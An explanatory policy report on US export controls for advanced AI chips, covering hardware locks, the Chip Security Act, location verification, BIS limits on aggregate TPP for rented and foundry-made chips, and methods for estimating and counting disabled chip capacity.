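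In published research, skilled people with laboratory equipment have read or altered protected values in some commercial chips and bypassed the checks on protected firmware in others. There is much less published evidence on whether anyone could do this reliably to the thousands of modern AI chips that a large training run would require.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He treats stopping a government that works openly as a harder goal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At those prices, spending a billion dollars to unlock 10,000 chips would cost $100,000 per chip, more than the chips themselves. If the attack worked every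 time, unlocking 100,000 chips for the same sum would add only $10,000 to the cost of each, well below the chip's price.

Ansari argues that the right standard is whether a lock reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, and that no lock can withstand a state. This standard makes sense under a treaty, where inspectors can visit and a broken seal has consequences. It helps little with a smuggled chip, because no inspector will see it. An expiring licence has an advantage for such a chip, which stops working when the licence runs out unless its owner can defeat the lock.

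### Kill switches and back doors

In July 2025, shortly after the US government said it would let NVIDIA sell the H20 to China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained back doors. Members of Congress had been calling for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. It also argued that no chip should have a back door or a kill switch, because hackers could find and exploit any control built for a government to use.

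CNAS, which supports hardware-enabled mechanisms, accepts part of this criticism. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device from the US National Security Agency, as a bad example because the agency built in a way for officials to reach private data. But CNAS argues that a well-designed mechanism needs no secret access. For example, an offline licence can work without sending anyone the owner's data, and outsiders could inspect the design.

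An open design answers the charge of spying better than the charge of control, because somebody still decides whether to sign the next licence, and a foreign customer may reasonably object to that. Petrie also warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, every chip that relied on it would stop working permanently. He recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. Joint signing would also make it harder for one government to cut off a customer by itself, though the parties would first have to agree on who the signers are.

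NVIDIA's objection is strongest against a lock that is the same in every chip, because one stolen key or one flaw could let a smuggler unlock all of them, or let a hacker shut down hospitals and banks along with AI companies. Putting many different locks on one die reduces that risk, but gives the maker more circuits to get right.

Another objection is that chip locks could push buyers toward foreign chipmakers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign makers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The piece also says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. No one has yet required chip locks, so those shipments can't be a reaction to them, but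 they suggest that Chinese buyers can get chips elsewhere.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, would require much less than the lock designs would provide. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the original version would have required advanced chips to verify their location before export, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

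A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the reply, but can't speed it up. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so the method depends on that key staying inside the chip.

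The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, calls location verification "a proven technology" that needs no kill switch, back door or change to the hardware. The Semiconductor Industry Association, as quoted by Townhall, calls the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that any required location check adds a new weakness to the chips. Networks routinely time replies, so supporters are right that the basic method is proven. The industry's doubts are more reasonable about whether the check would hold up against a hostile owner trying to get the chip's key.

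The later text avoids most of the dispute by letting exporters comply in other ways. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the bill offered in June for the annual defence bill, accepts regular on-site audits, signed statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks through software or firmware. It covers data-center chips under 3A090 and related entries, but not gaming cards. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose, and a year to issue a final rule, using techniques already feasible when the bill became law.

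Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs new hardware. It does not ban such requirements, and the department would keep its other powers over exports. After two years, the department would have to study stronger mechanisms and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat them at scale. It would also have to say whether chips with such mechanisms should get easier export terms, a cautious version of the exemption that BIS and RAND discussed.

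The cost to the government would be small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more staff, at a cost of about $12 million through 2031.

By early November the Senate's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two related bills, and the Trump administration had commented on them without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include all three in the final version, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-quality chips to China for at least eighteen months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.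 Congress has not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the June deadlines intact, the final rule on chip security is due by the end of 2027.

On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. That makes it hard for the company to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible. The software reports on chips but does not limit them, and it covers only companies that are openly NVIDIA customers. The H100 and its successors already have the signature checks that an expiring licence would need, but no maker has announced an AI chip that uses those checks to enforce one.

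## 2025 and 2026: adding up compute across many chips

Even without a lock on a chip, a government can count chips and limit the total. BIS's thresholds for single chips don't limit how many a buyer can get, so a buyer can make up for weak chips by getting more of them, as with the B30A. BIS had limited totals once before, in its 2022 definition of a supercomputer, but that covered only machines packed into one space. In 2025 it began writing limits on the combined TPP a customer could get.

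### The allowance of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost anywhere in the world. One exception would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The White House described this as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). At the article's figure of 15,832 TPP per H100, the allowance equals 1,699 H100s.

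Because the allowance was measured in TPP, a customer could not have gotten more total compute by ordering slower chips, as long as the chips stayed slow. But a customer who filled the allowance with chips their maker had cut to half speed, and then unlocked them, would have had twice the allowed TPP without importing more.

Nobody had to apply the allowance. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

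### The limit on rented compute

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites that advice and calls the new policy a significant shift.

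The new policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Restricted companies are those headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in any of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The requirement also applies after delivery, so a data center in Norway that starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company needs a licence even though the chips have not moved.

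To calculate aggregate TPP as BIS defined it, the exporter adds up the TPP of the specified chips or computers in the group, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The specified chips are those in parts "a" and "b" of ECCN 3A090. Each chip's TPP comes from its maker's published performance figures, so a partly disabled chip, if it is included at all, is counted at the performance it is sold with.

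| Chip | TPP | Number needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| NVIDIA H20, if it counted | 2,368 | 5,068 |

The H20 is just outside 3A090, so under this definition it adds nothing to the total. A data center could rent 50,000 H20s to a Chinese company, with a combined TPP of 118 million (as much as nearly 7,500 H100s), and its aggregate TPP would be zero. The same gap affects gaming cards, since 2,265 RTX 4090s, which have a TPP of about 5,300 each and are in 3A090, exceed the limit, while no number of RTX 4090 Ds would reach it because that card, at about 4,700, is outside the entry.

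Unlocking does not clearly change the sum either. If an owner lifted the limit on an RTX 5090 D, the card would exceed the threshold, but NVIDIA's brochure would still list the lower speed. BIS only assumes that the brochure is right, so it could insist on the real figure for an altered chip if it learned of the change.

TPP is also a rate, so the limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once and not to how much it uses in total. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s and together come to about 32 million. A company that rented 757 H100s would stay under the limit. It could do the same number of chip-hours in 153 days, or about five months instead of two. (This ignores the efficiency of the links, which would help the H100s.)

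BIS requires data centers to add up capacity across linked sites that share work, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers find no clear answer on whether to combine the access of separate restricted customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 700 H100s from one provider, each has access to 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they have access to 111 million. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises providers to track the total for each group of customers.

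BIS has a second test, based on a company's share of a data center's compute instead of the total. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of the compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has urged companies that read the rule more narrowly to disclose possible violations. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster consider BIS's claim contestable.

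Which line a Chinese company crosses first depends on the size of the data center. In one with 1,000 H100s, it crosses the 50 percent line at 501 chips, which total only 7.9 million TPP. In one with 100,000, it crosses the 12 million TPP line with less than 1 percent of the chips.

BIS will take comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's lawyers list the threshold and the method of adding up compute among the main points for industry to raise.

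### What the factory can see

A million GH100 dies add up to 15.8 billion TPP if NVIDIA sells them all as H100s, and to 2.4 billion if it sells them all as H20s. The foundry, the contract factory that makes the wafers, produces the same dies either way. The designer decides afterwards which parts to disable, and sometimes another company packages the dies.

A foundry can therefore know the exact size and structure of every die without knowing the TPP of the finished product. Its contract may even forbid it from analysing the customer's design file. This matters most when the customer lies. In 2024, researchers who opened a Huawei AI chip, the Ascend 910B, found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the dies for another Chinese design company, which passed them on.

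In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, was a data-center chip under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry. These companies could overcome the presumption in three ways.

The easiest way to show that a chip was below the thresholds was to have a designer BIS trusted, because a datasheet was then enough. BIS named 33 approved designers, among them NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Intel. It also accepted "authorized" designers, meaning companies based in Taiwan or in a country on either of two lists of friendly governments, if they agreed to have the foundry report on them. BIS first planned to require authorized designers to apply for approval after 13 April 2026. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and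 Application Deadline* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) moved the date to 31 December.

Otherwise a trusted company had to attest to the number of transistors in the finished package. This could be any of 24 approved packaging companies, or the foundry if it packaged the chip itself outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The count had to be under 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, BIS set the limit at 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, and gave no figure for 2028. The printed regulation's summary of the test mistakenly tells foundries to presume that chips *below* 30 billion transistors are restricted. BIS's introduction uses "exceeding", which makes sense.

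BIS gave foundries a quick way to count transistors, which is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. Suppose a process can fit 140 million (an invented figure). A die the size of GH100 then counts as 114 billion transistors, although it really has 80 billion, and any die above 214 square millimetres goes over the limit. If a foundry thinks this method overstates a particular chip's count, it can estimate the number from the design file instead. At GH100's real density, about 98 million per square millimetre, a die could then be as large as 305 square millimetres and stay within the limit.

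Neither method accounts for what the maker disables. GH100 has 80 billion transistors whether 132 or 78 of its core blocks are enabled, so an unknown company that ordered such a die and promised to sell it at the H20's speed would fail the test. An approved designer such as NVIDIA would only have to supply the H20's datasheet, so BIS was in effect judging approved designers by enabled performance.

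Some capable chips can pass the transistor test. The H100 gets about 198 TPP from each billion transistors on its die. A chip with 25 billion transistors and the same ratio would have a TPP of about 4,950, above the 4,800 threshold, and the foundry could still clear it. BIS considered a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of the phone and car chips that make up most orders, but it is less convincing for chips that a company designs to get around the test.

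### Objections from industry

In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most American chipmakers, asked BIS to drop the presumption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, or at least for those without high-bandwidth memory. It argued that such chips are unlikely to train AI models, which is fair for a chip working alone. But a 10-billion-transistor chip as efficient as the H100 would have a TPP of about 1,980 and a performance density of about 19, so the density limit would put it in 3A090.a.

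The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, which let several customers share the cost of prototypes. A batch usually has only a few hundred dies of each design, too few to matter for AI. If BIS insisted on a control, the association proposed a ceiling of 600 dies or 10 wafers for each user. It asked for similar treatment for chips that a foundry makes only to test its own process.

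Another complaint was that the foundry sometimes needed a statement from the packaging company before it could ship the wafers there. The packager could not have examined a finished product yet, so it could only vouch for a plan.

The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. Designers add these so that the chemical and polishing steps work evenly across the die. BIS had told foundries that count from the design file to include both active and passive transistors. The association has a good case, because dummy transistors do nothing and cannot be turned on. The same argument would not justify leaving out a switched-off core block, which may work perfectly well.

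In November 2026 BIS tightened the rule. According to the National Law Review, foundries and packagers can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption for some designers' chips. The change covers companies that are located in, or have a parent based in, China, other countries on three of BIS's restricted lists, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Their chips stay under the presumption unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer, and under the 2025 rule a company headquartered in China can be neither. A Chinese designer's television chip with 5 billion transistors is now under the same presumption as an AI chip with 80 billion, so the foundry has to treat it as needing a licence.

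BIS also began requiring a licence, for any destination, for 3A090.a chips that foundries make for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's lawyers expect immediate disruption for designers in Israel, because Israel is not on the lists of countries whose designers can qualify as authorized.

Within days of the rule, TSMC had reportedly stopped shipments to Chinese design companies, including chips made on some decade-old processes used for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). BIS has made evasion through a front company harder, since a small die no longer helps, but its test for these designers no longer measures anything about the chip.

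### Estimating a fleet from outside

Regulators can ask American data centers and foundries for records, but usually not those in China, so anyone estimating a Chinese company's compute must rely on indirect evidence. Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best-known alternative to NVIDIA's, show how disabled and defective cores distort these estimates.

Huawei has sold the Ascend 910B in several versions, with roughly 20 to 25 cores in use and different clock speeds. Based on their advertised speeds, their TPPs range from about 4,500 to about 6,400. The later 910C puts two of these dies in one package, for a TPP of about 12,000.

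Estimates often start with the number of dies. An analyst multiplies the number of wafers the factory can process by the number of dies on each wafer and by the yield. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's AI chips at about 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. But yield depends on which products the chipmaker sells. A die with 21 working cores has to be scrapped if the only product needs 24, but it can be sold if there is also a 20-core version.

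The following example is invented, though its chips resemble the 910B. A factory makes a million dies of 665 square millimetres, each with 25 cores that cover 70 percent of the area. The dies have a high flaw rate of 0.5 per square centimetre, and a flaw outside the cores ruins the die. Huawei sells one version with 24 cores and a TPP of 6,000, and another with 20 cores and a TPP of 5,000.

Dies average one flaw outside the cores, and the 37 percent with no such flaw survive. Among the survivors, about 32 percent have at most one flawed core, and nearly 97 percent have at most five. The factory gets about 120,000 dies for the better version and another 237,000 for the weaker one. Its yield is 12 percent counting only the better version and 36 percent counting both. The chips it sells have a combined TPP of about 1.9 billion, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s.

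| What the analyst counts | Estimated TPP (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Every die on the wafers, at 6,000 each | 6.0 | three times too high |
| The 36 percent that work, at 6,000 each | 2.1 | 12 percent too high |
| The 12 percent good enough for the better version, at 6,000 each | 0.7 | 62 percent too low |
| Packages of two dies, mistaken for single dies at 6,000 each | 1.1 | 44 percent too low |

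The last row applies to counts of finished chips. These counts avoid the yield problem, because a sold chip presumably works, but "one chip" can mean one die or two. The 572,000 AI chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in the first half of 2026 would equal about 181,000 H100s if all were single-die chips with a TPP of 5,000, and about 434,000 if all were 910Cs. The actual shipments were a mix that included newer models, so the chip count alone leaves a wide range of possible compute.

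Estimates based on revenue divide sales by an average price, which depends on which version of the die the maker sold. At an invented price of $25,000 for an H200, NVIDIA's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 would be 96,000 chips and 1.5 billion TPP. The same revenue from H20s at $12,000 (also invented) would be 200,000 chips and less than 0.5 billion TPP. Revenue is even less useful for estimating Huawei's compute, because Huawei doesn't publish its Ascend sales separately and sells many of the chips inside its own servers.

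Electricity is easier to observe, because a large data center needs a substation that satellites can see. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts. An H100 draws 700 watts, and if the rest of the server and the cooling use as much again, 10 megawatts can run about 7,100 H100s, with a combined TPP of 113 million. An H20 draws about 400 watts, so on the same assumption 10 megawatts could run 12,500 of them, with a combined TPP of 30 million. An analyst who didn't know which chips were inside could be wrong by a factor of nearly four. Ascend chips have done less arithmetic per watt than NVIDIA's best, so using NVIDIA's ratio for a Huawei data center overestimates its compute. An advantage of measuring power over the other methods is that unlocked chips would probably draw more of it.

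If the analyst knows the models and numbers of the chips, the simplest method is to add up their TPP. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of the world's AI chips, gives its totals in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's. By TPP, an H20 is 0.15 of an H100, a 910B is between 0.28 and 0.40, and a 910C is about 0.76. The unit makes fleets easy to compare, but it ignores memory, so it understates the H20's usefulness for running models. It also measures only enabled performance. A million GH100 dies count as a million H100-equivalents if sold as H100s but as 150,000 if sold as H20s, and the smaller total doesn't show that the same dies could have been sold as H100s.

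How much that matters depends on why the maker disabled the parts. In the invented Ascend factory, about 523,000 working cores are switched off, mostly in dies that had 21 to 23 good cores and became 20-core chips. Turning them all on would add about 7 percent to the total TPP. The factory is short of good dies, so it has no reason to waste them. NVIDIA's H20 has 85 percent less TPP than the H100, though nearly all of its dies could have been H100s. A verifier who learned only that both companies ship chips with disabled cores would miss this difference.

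### Three ways to count disabled capacity

Suppose two governments agree to limit a company's compute to 400 million TPP, and inspectors have to check its stock. All the figures are invented. The company owns 60,000 chips of four types:

| Type | Number | TPP as sold | TPP of the whole die | What holds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | Nothing to limit |
| Fused | 20,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 | Fuses |
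| Firmware-limited | 20,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 | Signed firmware |
| Salvaged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | Fuses, and the disabled cores are broken |

The inspectors can count every chip at the performance it was sold with, as BIS does. They can instead count attainable performance, which credits firmware-limited chips with their full speed because owners have removed such limits before, but leaves fused chips at 2,000 because no owner is known to have restored fused cores. Or they can add a share of the disabled capacity based on how likely somebody is to unlock it, say 5 percent for working cores disabled by fuses and 30 percent for those disabled by firmware. For comparison, the last row shows the total for whole dies, which is close to what a foundry's transistor count would measure.

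| Method | Full | Fused | Firmware-limited | Salvaged | Total (millions of TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 160 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 290 |
| Attainable | 160 | 40 | 320 | 50 | 570 |
| Discounted | 160 | 54 | 124 | 50 | 388 |
| Whole die | 160 | 320 | 320 | 60 | 860 |

Counting chips as sold is the easiest method to check, because inspectors need only the model numbers and datasheets. The company passes easily. But if somebody publishes a way around the firmware lock, its real total immediately rises from 290 million to 570 million, while the count stays the same. The method also gives companies a reason to buy chips whose limits they expect to break.

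Counting attainable performance avoids that surprise, but the company fails the inspection even if the lock never breaks, and it would have to give up chips it had used only at low speed. If that happened regularly, buyers would avoid chips with changeable limits, and makers who wanted to sell to them would use fuses. That might be good for the inspectors, but everyone would lose the flexibility of limits that a maker can raise later.

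The discounted total is the hardest to defend, because a flaw in signed firmware usually unlocks every chip that has it. The 20,000 firmware-limited chips will almost certainly add either 40 million or 320 million to the total, not 124 million. A discount makes more sense for fuses, if a laboratory has to work on each die separately and only some attempts succeed. The odds are also guesses, and the company and the inspectors would have good reason to argue about them. At 35 percent instead of 30, the total would be 402 million and the company would fail.

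For firmware limits, inspectors would do better to ask who holds the signing key. An American company's key is little use to a Chinese data center unless somebody steals it or finds a way around it. But if Huawei sold firmware-limited chips to a Chinese data center, and both answered to a government that wanted the extra compute, Huawei could sign new firmware that lifts the limit. The usual definition of attainable performance leaves out the maker's help, which is the main risk here. In that case, inspectors should count the chips at full speed. They could reasonably count fused chips at the speed they were sold at, whoever made them, because even the maker can't restore a burned fuse.

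This approach requires the inspectors to know which kind of limit each chip has, which datasheets rarely include. They could ask the maker for the design and test a sample to confirm it. NVIDIA has not published how it limits the H20, and a stock of a million could count as either 2.4 billion or 15.8 billion TPP, depending on the kind of limit.
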